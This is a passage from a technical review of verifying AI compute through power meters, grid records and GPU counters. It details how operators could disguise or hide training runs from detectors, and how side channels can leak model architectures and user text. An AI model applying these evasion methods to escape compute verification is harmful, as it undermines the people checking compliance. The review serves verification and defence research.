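The cells on a path that stays at 0.9375 Hz sum to 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9, which gives a score of 9/4 = 2.25. The bold cells sum to 16, and subtracting a penalty of 2 for moving up two bins gives that path a score of 14/4 = 3.5.

A real recording has 23³⁶ possible paths, too many to try, so the tracker works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin. After frame 2, the best path to 0.9375 Hz has 8 points. Moving up one bin loses 1 point and gains 4, which gives 11 points at 1.0000 Hz in frame 3. The same move again gives 14 in frame 4.

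Inference also produces high contrasts, but in unrelated places. If the four 4s alternated between the top and bottom rows and all the other cells were 0, each jump would subtract 3 from the path's total and the best path would score only 2.25. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

### Detection rates and the meter they require

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the inference traces exceeded it. When the training runs were not disguised, the tracker detected all of them at step-rate drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. The simple peak test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

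The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the tracker's detection rate fell to 33%, and with one-second averages it fell to 32%. Two readings per second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second.

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at each facility, so a verifier would want to combine many windows before acting.

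### Disguised runs over five minutes and over a day

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows the detector and its threshold. They tried eight classes of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Adding irregular idle time between steps hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take 2.6 times as long.

The exception was varying the amount of work that goes into each weight update. The strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows and kept the chips fully busy. Its cost is that the model learns less from the same data. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns:

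progress per update = B / (B + N)

An update with batch size B makes B/(B + N) of the progress of an ideal update, where N is the noise scale, so a batch of size N makes half the ideal progress. In the researchers' test, N was about 14 micro-batches. A normal batch of 8 micro-batches therefore makes 8/22, or 36%, of the ideal progress. A batch of 64 makes 82%, which is only 2.3 times the progress for eight times the data.

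To measure the extra compute required, they trained a language model with 30 million parameters. The version that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, or 81% more after they retuned the optimizer. Another version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more compute. These figures may not apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. The formula predicts a smaller increase in compute when the noise scale is large compared with the normal batch size, although it underestimated the increase in this test.

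A disguise that works for five minutes can still fail over a day. Kimpson and colleagues gave each window a value p, the share of inference windows that score at least as high. They then multiplied together a factor for each window:

evidence factor = 1 / (2√p)

If only 1% of inference windows score as high as the one observed, the monitor multiplies the evidence by 5. For the least suspicious window, it halves the evidence. The monitor raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which should keep false alarms to about 0.1% of runs however long the verifier watches. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work.

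With this rule, the monitor caught every run with the 55% disguise within six hours. It caught 44% of runs with the strongest disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all the remaining 13%, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching longer would not help. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its step rate, which the simulation chose at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a rate that was harder to detect, so the monitor would probably catch fewer than 87% of that operator's most strongly disguised runs within a day.

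### Other loads with a steady rhythm

The tracker detects any regular cycle, whether or not training produces it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a power controller that switches up and down, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a non-AI program running in a loop. They tested three classifiers on these loads, two of which combined the tracker's score with other features. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training. They expect that servers working only on prefill, or on large offline batches, could cause the same mistake.

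Gravitational-wave observatories list the frequencies their own equipment produces and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make such a list for each facility, but would need access to the hardware. An operator who knew the list could also train at one of the ignored frequencies.

The threshold's reliability also depends on the simulated inference used to set it, which Kimpson and colleagues have not compared with recordings. They suggest setting the threshold from periods when a real facility is known not to be training. Detection is harder at a facility permitted to run smaller training jobs, because their cycles would also appear in the total power. Judging a run's size requires energy measurements, which only loosely constrain the amount of computation.

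### Smoothing power to protect the grid

Even operators with nothing to hide have a reason to flatten the signal, because a load that pulses at a natural frequency of power lines or generator shafts can build up damaging oscillations. Choukse and colleagues describe utility limits on how fast a customer's power may change and how strongly it may oscillate within a critical range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. The tracker's whole search range lies inside that band. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites proposals to add oscillation limits to the requirements for connecting to the grid.

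One remedy is filler, software that gives chips pointless calculations when they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built a version that slows training by less than 5%. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's full-scale use of filler in a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The program runs all the time, can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, and slows training by less than 3%. They report that it completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw.

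This is a serious problem for facility-level detection because it comes from a real cluster of the size verifiers care most about. But Meta was checking whether the load was smooth enough for the grid, which is an easier standard to meet than hiding from a detector. The polling system that Ardestani and colleagues describe reads power equipment at most once every three seconds, so a faster meter might still show a small pulse. The tracker could use that pulse, because contrast depends on how far a signal stands above its surroundings, not on its absolute size.

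In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, raising the power between bursts of computing did not hide the training run from the tracker. That may be partly because of the eight small background jobs, which would stand out more once the main run's power became flat. The result therefore doesn't show whether the tracker would find a smoothed run from that run's power alone.

Some new chips have built-in power smoothing. Operators of NVIDIA's GB200 chips can set a minimum power and limit how fast power rises and falls. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) notes that the minimum can be at most 90% of rated power, which leaves a swing of about 10% for a job that reaches the full rating.

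Energy storage can flatten the load without changing the chips' work. *EasyRider* spreads millisecond-scale power changes over 30 seconds or more, which would remove a one-second cycle almost entirely. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype with $3,500 of parts (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026). At that price, the parts for a 150-megawatt data centre would cost about $53 million, a small fraction of the cost of its GPUs. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their cycles partly cancel, which needs no storage.

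A verifier therefore can't treat a flat load as evidence of cheating. If the operator smooths the load with energy storage, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither position helps against filler or built-in smoothing, because these flatten the power draw of the chips themselves.

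### Undeclared sites on the public grid

A meter at a declared data centre cannot detect training elsewhere. Parshall asks whether US electricity records could expose undeclared sites. He starts with a group of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would allow without registration. The servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes use.

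A training site with its own meter is easy to pick out because it runs day and night. Its load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, is close to 1 when training is constant, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro in Canada cut electricity theft by over 80% by comparing readings from different points on its network to find illegal cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that these farms drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

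An operator could instead place the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the chips would go unnoticed if the host's average load were at least five times theirs, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip group. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 such groups. If inspectors visited 2,649 random hosts a year, they would cover 2.25% of them in two years, and the chance of missing every group would be:

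(1 − 0.0225)¹³¹ ≈ 5%

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 13 sites, which raises the number of inspections to about 24,000 a year. These figures assume that inspectors detect the run whenever they visit a site hosting part of it, and that screening catches every group too large for its host to conceal. The simple screen Parshall tested missed 17% to 26% of those groups, which would roughly double the number of inspections. The method also depends on untampered meters and does not cover off-grid sites.

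Parshall also tested whether the training pulse is visible from the grid, by adding recorded GPU power from real training jobs to real recordings of other electricity use. Unlike in Kimpson and colleagues' traces, both parts were measured, though the GPU power came from software readings. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendices reporting these tests.

Whether a detector could find the pulse depended on how the chips were wired. Commercial power lines have three conductors, called phases. When all 16 chips drew from one phase, the detector found the pulse in every hour, both at a building's meter and at a point carrying 1.2 megavolt-amperes, several times the building's load. When the chips drew equally from all three phases, the pulse mostly disappeared into the background. At the building's meter, the detector could still find a Llama training job with a large power swing in two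 of three seasons, but it rarely found a fine-tuning job with a smaller swing.

The jobs took 10 to 16 seconds per step, much longer than the roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds that Kimpson and colleagues assume. Their tracker would need to search lower frequencies to find such a slow cycle and use longer frames to resolve it. The pulse can't yet be used to screen for training runs nationwide because it would produce too many false alarms. Parshall aimed for one false alarm a day per line, which would add up to about 6 million a month across 200,000 US distribution lines.

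### Training spread over many sites

Low-communication training makes small sites useful for large runs. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated an operator with two years, connections of 100 megabits per second, and at most 16 H100s' worth of computing power per site.

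| Training compute (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equal in quality to a well-planned single-site run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

For larger runs, the last column is lower than the first because a small site can't hold a large model, so the operator trains a smaller model on far more data than is efficient.

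The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so most of the table is extrapolation. Parshall adapted the same simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and got 298 sites for 10²⁶ operations with the same memory limit, compared with Rahman's 4,706. Inspectors would find a run with thousands of sites much more easily than one with a few hundred.

Spreading a training run across sites weakens the facility-level signal but does not necessarily remove it. The chips within each site still train in step, so a meter there can record a pulse. But the sites don't have to train in step with one another, and a meter further up the grid would record many small, unrelated cycles. An operator could get the same effect in a single large data centre by dividing its chips into independent groups. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training without a common step. Pauses to exchange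 updates might add a slower pattern, but Parshall found no published power measurements of this kind of training.

Rahman expects small sites to escape thermal and electrical monitoring altogether. Parshall's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for a site with its own meter but largely right for one inside a factory. Rahman recommends registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory would also have to register, whatever their computing power. This requirement would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about half.

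## How much computation a power reading leaves unaccounted for

Recognising a training run does not establish its size. Power looks like a natural way to measure size because a chip cannot compute without using energy. Rahman and Tajdari go further and argue that energy use makes training impossible to hide:

1. Every operation uses energy.
2. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference.
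3. Training on a given number of tokens therefore uses about three times as much energy.
4. An operator can move this energy use around or train less, but cannot train on the same number of tokens with the energy of inference.

The first two steps are sound, but the third assumes that every operation uses the same energy, and the fourth helps a verifier only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed. A power meter measures only watts. Training the earlier 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens a second takes 42 trillion operations a second, and so does processing prompts with it at 3,000 tokens a second. If every operation uses the same energy, the meter gives the same reading for both.

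Some of a chip's power also has little to do with its work. *FCDC* (2026), which proposes a new type of chip for attention, measured the energy an NVIDIA A40 used for attention during prefill. The measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times an estimate based on operations and memory traffic, mainly because the estimate left out the card's baseline power, which was about 70 watts at idle.

### What one operation costs

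In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = rF + P₀

In the equation P = rF + P₀, P is the power in watts, r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, which includes idle power and cooling. If r were fixed, a verifier could subtract P₀ from P and divide by r to get F.

To measure how much r varies, they ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 configurations. The multiplication takes about 17 billion operations regardless of the input values. The energy per operation, including overhead, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25.

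| What changes | Range | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers | 13.5 |
| Data values | All zeros to patterns in which every bit keeps changing | 1.88 |
| Supply voltage | About 10% either side of normal | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |
| Memory location | On-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 |

A chip's power draw depends partly on the data it processes, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that power depends less on the values in a matrix than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. On an A100, multiplying random numbers drew 67% more power than the same multiplication with a fixed value, according to the summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable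 MoE Training* (2026). *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, by Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, found power differences of nearly 40% on an A100, with almost no change in running time.

Memory location has a small effect in large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times after loading it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory.

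Power can stay constant while the rate of computation changes. Large matrix multiplications often push a chip to its power cap, which is about 1,000 watts on a B200, and the chip then slows its clock to stay within the cap. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that moves less data and uses 5.6% less energy per multiplication than the best version in NVIDIA's library. It ran 5.2% faster under the same cap, but a meter would read about 1,000 watts for either program.

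### Counting operations when the operator is honest

An honest operator has no reason to vary these factors, so power is then a fairly good measure of computation. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tested this with 88 small language-model training configurations on two V100s. It fitted a formula to two-thirds of them and used it to estimate the number of operations in the rest. With power as the only input, the median error was 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs increased the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all the signals reduced it to 10.4%.

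These conditions were favourable because every configuration was known to be training, used 16-bit numbers and kept both GPUs at least 80% busy. The researcher then acted as an operator trying to get a low estimate without more than doubling the GPU-hours. The most successful approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The number format stayed the same throughout, although it has the largest effect on energy per operation.

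### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work a power reading could fail to reveal when the operator chooses all these factors. They give the verifier a perfect meter and assume that it has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. The meter records the total energy over a period of T seconds:

E = rD + qH + E₀

- D is the number of declared operations, and r is their average energy cost.
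- H is the number of hidden operations, and q is their average energy cost.
- E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier knows only that r lies between a lowest value r₁ and a highest value r₂, and that the overhead power lies in a range ΔP watts wide. An honest operator could have done expensive declared work with high overhead, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. A cheating operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden work:

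H ≤ [(r₂ − r₁)D + ΔP × T] / q

To express this as a share of what the chip can do, divide by RT, where R is the chip's peak speed in the declared number format. Let h be the share of that capacity that the declared work uses, D/RT. The energy limit is then:

energy limit = h(r₂ − r₁)/q + ΔP/(qR)

It rises with h because more declared work gives more cover. But the hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which gives a second limit:

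capacity limit = γ(1 − h)

Here γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by R. The bound β is the smaller of the two limits. If β is 1, the meter reading is consistent with as much hidden work as the chip could do in the whole period at its peak speed in the declared format.

### An A100 that is half full

Suppose an A100's declared work uses 16-bit numbers and fills half its capacity. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Each second, the declared work performs 156 trillion operations, which take at least half a second. The chip could perform up to 312 trillion 8-bit operations in the remaining time. That is as many operations as it can perform in a full second with 16-bit numbers, so the capacity limit is 1.

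For the energy limit, the paper's measurements put r between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for 16-bit work. The declared work could legitimately have used 342 joules but can use as little as 172, which leaves 170 joules unaccounted for. The overhead range adds another 41.2 joules. This range runs from the power draw of a cold, idle card to that of a card that has just finished heavy work, with a 5% allowance for meter error.

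The last input is q, the energy used per hidden operation. Kimpson and colleagues measured how fast total energy rose as they added more hidden work to a fixed 10-second period. The operations that used the least energy, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, took about 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 211 joules is enough for 414 trillion operations, or 1.33 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. Time therefore limits the hidden work before energy does, so β is 1.

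| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is 1.16, at the point where the two limits meet. That point is close to ordinary practice, since Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about 50% of a chip's theoretical peak.

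If the hidden work must also use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for hidden training because they don't think 8-bit integers are practical for training a frontier model. The assumption is weaker for newer chips because developers have used them to train large models with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

The intended worst case of 1.16 could be too low. The A100's clock speed barely changed during the experiments, so the range for r leaves out most of the effect of voltage. Hidden operations may also use less than 0.51 picojoules each. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an A100 running matrix instructions continuously performed 3.41 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 0.29 picojoules per operation. With that value for q, the formula gives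 a worst case of about 1.5.

### A test with matched energy

The formula also assumes that an operator can minimize the energy per declared operation, the overhead and the energy per hidden operation all at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work they could hide. They compared pairs of 10-second runs on an A100, where both runs in a pair did the same number of declared 16-bit operations. The honest run used data that took more energy to process. The cheating run used data that took less, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. They counted the cheating run as undetected if its energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

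When the declared work used 10% of capacity, the hidden work used 19%. The honest run consumed 1,291 joules on average and the cheating run 1,279. The largest amount of hidden work that passed was 41% of capacity, with declared work at 21.6%. The formula's upper limit at that level is 72%. With much more declared work, the cheating run no longer fitted into 10 seconds, because the test programs ran well below the chip's published peak speeds.

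The hidden operations in this test used 0.54 picojoules each, nearly as little as multiplying zeros. Useful calculations take more energy, so the same amount would have been enough for fewer of them. The result shows that a meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that an operator could have trained a model with them.

### Bringing the bound down

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The conditions in each row below also apply to the rows after it.

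| Added condition | What it requires | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is confirmed | Proof that the declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and memory location are known | Trustworthy readings from the chip, locked clocks or a new external sensor | Not calculated |
| The verifier reruns the declared work | The operator's code and data, and similar chips | 0.34 |
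| Hidden work costs as much as a tested language-model calculation | An assumption about what the operator would hide | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold | An assumption that it was in use throughout | 0.059 |

By rerunning the declared work, the verifier can measure how much energy it should have used, so the operator can no longer overstate that amount. The bound of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's and operator's chips differ by at most 0.05 picojoules per operation. Energy use on four A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%, but chips from different manufacturers could differ more. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be about 0.54.

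Rerunning also helps only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the operator can run the same work at a different voltage and change its energy use by up to half, which leaves the bound at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no current method gives a verifier the clock speed. They suggest that an antenna near the rack might pick it up, but have not tested this. Every figure below 1.16 in the table therefore depends on a measurement that verifiers cannot yet make.

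The largest reduction in the bound comes from assuming a value for q based on a real workload. Kimpson and colleagues took a layer from a trained language model, converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Its operations used at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. With that value for q, the formula gives a bound of about 0.40 even without a rerun.

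But 2.53 picojoules is more energy than any 16-bit multiplication consumed in the first experiment. A better-written program could probably do the same calculation with less. If it needed only 1 picojoule, the bound in that row would rise from 0.071 to 0.18. Kimpson and colleagues present the 2.53-picojoule figure as a case study and do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy.

Even 0.059 is a lot of computation in a large data centre. Together, 10,000 A100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the same fraction applied to them, about 6 × 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed, roughly a sixth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The paper measures single chips and gives no formula for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide declared work among the chips.

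Even a precise total of the computation performed would give the verifier limited information. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong essay on verifying AI agreements, argues that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough to prevent covert development.

### Counting chip-hours instead

Baker and colleagues had already warned that no simple conversion from power to operations exists. One of their alternatives uses the meter only to determine how many hours each chip was active. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

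chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Suppose 1,000 A100s run for 100 hours, and the verifier assumes that good software reaches 50% of peak speed. A declared run of 4.5 × 10²² operations accounts for about 80,000 of the 100,000 chip-hours, and the operator has to explain the other 20,000. This method avoids estimating the energy per operation but requires a good estimate of the fraction of peak speed that the software reaches. An honest operator whose software reached only 40% of peak would need all 100,000 chip-hours for the declared run, and the verifier would see the same numbers.

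Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software. An operator with better software than the verifier thinks possible, however, could finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for something else. For this case, Baker and colleagues propose watching for changes in the power pattern, which might reveal the new software.

### Why classifiers can still recognise training

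Classifiers achieve high detection rates even though energy is a weak measure of computation, because most of them rely on how the signal varies over time. A chip that alternates every half-second between 300 and 500 watts uses the same energy each second as one that draws a steady 400 watts, but a classifier can easily tell the two signals apart. Neither Kimpson's signature check nor Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses features that depend on the absolute size of the signal.

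Each dip in power at a weight update marks the end of a training step, but the step could have run at 30% or 60% of the chip's peak speed. A verifier could get an upper limit on the computation by multiplying the time spent training by the peak speed, provided the classifier had found all the training.

The matched-energy test does not show whether a classifier would have missed the hidden work, because that work consisted of plain multiplications with no training steps. Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy, but they expect that a verifier could learn more from the full power trace by accounting for how quickly a real chip's power can change.

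## Recovering a network's architecture from counters, timing and memory traffic

A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly serving a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that classifiers examining a model's answers may miss a swap within the same model family. The chip's activity offers another check, because a smaller network loads fewer weights and does less arithmetic.

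Architecture recovery means working out the number, type and size of a network's layers without seeing its code or weights. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes a model's architecture as essentially the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and these operations determine what the chip does at each moment.

Recognising one model from a known list is easier than recovering an unknown architecture. A verifier with recordings of ten networks only has to find the closest match, but a simple classifier will name one of the ten even when the chip is running a different network. Neither task reveals the weights. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip research, side channels have leaked architectures, but none can reliably recover the billions of weights in a large language model. A model and its fully fine-tuned copy have the same architecture, so architecture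 recovery cannot distinguish them.

### From a layer to its bytes and back

Software turns each layer of a network into one or more kernels. In a typical language model, these multiply the incoming data by the query, key and value matrices, compute attention from the results, and apply several more matrices. This sequence repeats for every layer, so counting the repetitions gives the number of layers. The size of the matrices determines how long each kernel runs and how much data it loads.

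Suppose the model represents each token by d numbers, where d is its hidden width. In the simplest design, the query, key and value matrices each have d rows and d columns, which makes 3d² weights. If each weight takes b bytes, generating one token requires the chip to load:

bytes loaded ≈ 3bd²

The chip also loads the d numbers that represent the token, but these add almost nothing. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and normally uses two bytes per weight, so the three matrices take 3 × 2 × 4,096², or 100.7 million bytes. A verifier who reads that figure from a counter can reverse the calculation:

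d ≈ √(bytes loaded / 3b) = √(100.7 million / 6) ≈ 4,096

Because the width is calculated from a square root, a counter reading that is 10% too high makes the width only about 5% too high. The verifier can apply the same method to the layer's other matrices. For Llama 2 7B, these matrices bring the total to 202 million weights per layer, so the 32 layers account for 6.5 billion of the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

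Timing gives a looser constraint. An H100 with 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth needs at least 30 microseconds to load 100.7 MB. If it generates a token every 10 milliseconds for a single user, it can load at most 33.5 GB per token, or about 17 billion two-byte weights. A small model on a slower chip could take just as long, so timing sets an upper limit on size but no lower limit. The upper limit also fails if a smaller model drafts several tokens and the server checks them in one pass through the weights.

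Engineers already do this calculation in the forward direction, predicting speed from architecture. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) predicted how long Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters would take to answer on one to eight GPUs, and came within 13% of NVIDIA's reported times. These sizes are far enough apart that a 13% error would rarely make a verifier mistake one model for another, if the verifier knew the rest of the set-up.

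### Early attacks on GPUs

Most work on architecture recovery comes from security researchers, who study attackers trying to copy a network. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites two early attacks that put a spy program on the victim's GPU. Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) used NVIDIA's functions for tracking GPU resources. *Leaky DNN* (Wei and colleagues, 2020) used performance counters and exploited how a GPU switches between programs. Both attacks targeted kinds of network that predate today's large language models.

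Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, assumed an attacker with physical access to the machine. In their method, later published as DeepSniffer, the attacker probes the PCIe link to see when each kernel starts and ends, and the GPU's memory link to see which addresses the chip reads and writes. The attacker does not need the data itself, so encrypting it would not stop the attack.

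The method has three steps:

1. Identify the type of each layer from its kernels' running time, the amount of data they read and write, and how long ago the GPU produced the data they use.
2. Connect the layers. If one layer writes to an address and a later layer reads from it, the first feeds the second.
3. Estimate the dimensions from the amount of data that enters and leaves each layer.

The first step is the hardest because a single convolution, the main operation in an image classifier, can launch more than ten kernels, and NVIDIA's library has seven ways to compute it. Labels based on these measurements alone were wrong for about 30% of kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. The layers of a network also tend to follow certain orders. For example, designers rarely put a convolution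 directly before a fully connected layer, since both are linear operations.

The researchers trained the system on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known image classifiers. The error rate is the number of layers that must be added, removed or replaced to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. It was 2% for VGG-16, 4% for ResNet-34 and 7% for ResNet-152, but 12% for Inception and 13% for NASNet-Large, which have more complicated connections. For ResNet-34, the system got every convolution right but predicted two activation layers that did not exist. When the researchers added 30% random noise to the read and write volumes, the average error rate on the random networks rose from about 8% to 16%.

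This was genuine recovery, because the system assembled each network layer by layer and had no list of finished networks to choose from. But the third step often leaves several candidates. For a convolution, the output height is:

output height = (input height + 2 × padding − filter size) / stride + 1

A 3-pixel filter with 1 pixel of padding and a 5-pixel filter with 2 pixels of padding both keep a 224-pixel-high image at the same height. To tell them apart, the attacker needs more than the output height, such as the amount of weight data, which is 2.8 times as large for the 5-pixel filter.

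Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an NVIDIA K40, a GPU from 2013, and used NVIDIA's profiler to imitate what a probe would record instead of probing a real connection. The K40's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe could reach the wires, but an H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so a verifier would have to open the package to attach a probe. On current data-centre GPUs, the chip's own counters are the practical source of the same information.

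### Language models on newer GPUs

Chaudhuri and colleagues moved to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and to a data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA A40. They read power and temperature about seven times a second with NVIDIA's command-line tool, which needed no special privileges. In their scenario, the attacker rents one part of a GPU that the provider has divided among several customers. The sensors cover the whole card, so the attacker's readings also reflect the victim's workload.

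They recorded nine transformers of their own design, with 100 two-minute recordings of each, and trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings. On the rest, it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. For the models with 16 heads, it predicted the right number of layers in 77 of 80 recordings (96%).

They then tested eight published language models from four families and identified the family with an average accuracy of 89%. Within the T5 family, they predicted the number of attention heads with 100% accuracy. But the four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so this is the same as recognising which of the four is running. Likewise, predicting the number of layers in Meta's two models meant choosing between 12 and 24.

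Every architecture in the test was also in the training data, so the study shows only that the classifiers can recognize architectures they have already seen. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they trained the classifiers to detect known patterns, and argue that popular models share a small set of designs. Recognizing known designs may be enough for an attacker, but a verifier who suspects an undeclared model has less reason to assume that it resembles a published one.

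With a second program running on the same GPU, average accuracy was still 89% for the model family, 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5. But the largest language models tested had about 3 billion parameters, and all the language models used a translation-style design in which one half of the network reads the input and the other writes the output. Most current chatbots have only the half that writes. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable telemetry in more sensitive settings, including confidential computing and GPUs divided among customers. An operator who did so would also deny a verifier the readings.

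Other recent attacks on language models look for information about users. *MoEcho* (2025) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. On an NVIDIA A6000, Nsight's counters showed how many tokens each expert processed, because a kernel's number of threads grows with the number of tokens. A second technique used memory-access times to recover the order in which the model used its experts. This technique tests memory locations belonging to experts 0 to 63, so the attacker must already know the architecture.

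*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a probe on one GPU that detects a language model running on another through delays in the server's shared memory. If the model keeps some of its data in the main processor's memory, the probe can recover the length of its answers. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the text from the main processor's cache, with average errors of 5% for answers and 17% for prompts. These results give operators a reason to resist fine-grained monitoring, because the access that lets a verifier check a model's architecture may also expose what its users write.

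### Testing a claimed size with Wave

Wave, which Xu, Gong and colleagues presented at a computer architecture conference in March 2026, uses Nsight Compute counters to test an operator's claim that a model has at least, or at most, a certain number of parameters. This is a narrower problem than recovering the full architecture. Wave treats relations between a layer's dimensions and the counters, such as the byte formula above, as constraints, then searches for a set of dimensions that fits the readings but contradicts the claim.

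A minimum size protects a cloud customer who is paying for a large model. To test it, Wave searches for a smaller model that would explain the readings. A maximum size would suit a rule that restricts large models, and there Wave searches for a larger one. The code that sept-usc published tests each kind of claim once when it is true and once when it is false:

| Claim | Claimed size ÷ true size | Claim is | Correct result |
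|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.75 | True | No model below the minimum fits |
| Minimum | 1.25 | False | A model below the minimum fits |
| Maximum | 0.75 | False | A model above the maximum fits |
| Maximum | 1.25 | True | No model above the maximum fits |

When the claim is false, the real model is one of the solutions, so Wave can miss it only if errors in the counters or formulas push its dimensions outside the constraints. Looser constraints would prevent such misses, but they would also let more wrong models fit, causing more false alarms against honest operators.

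All four claims have a margin of error of a quarter of the model's size. That is precise enough to detect a provider replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, but not to show whether an operator has exceeded a size limit by 10%.

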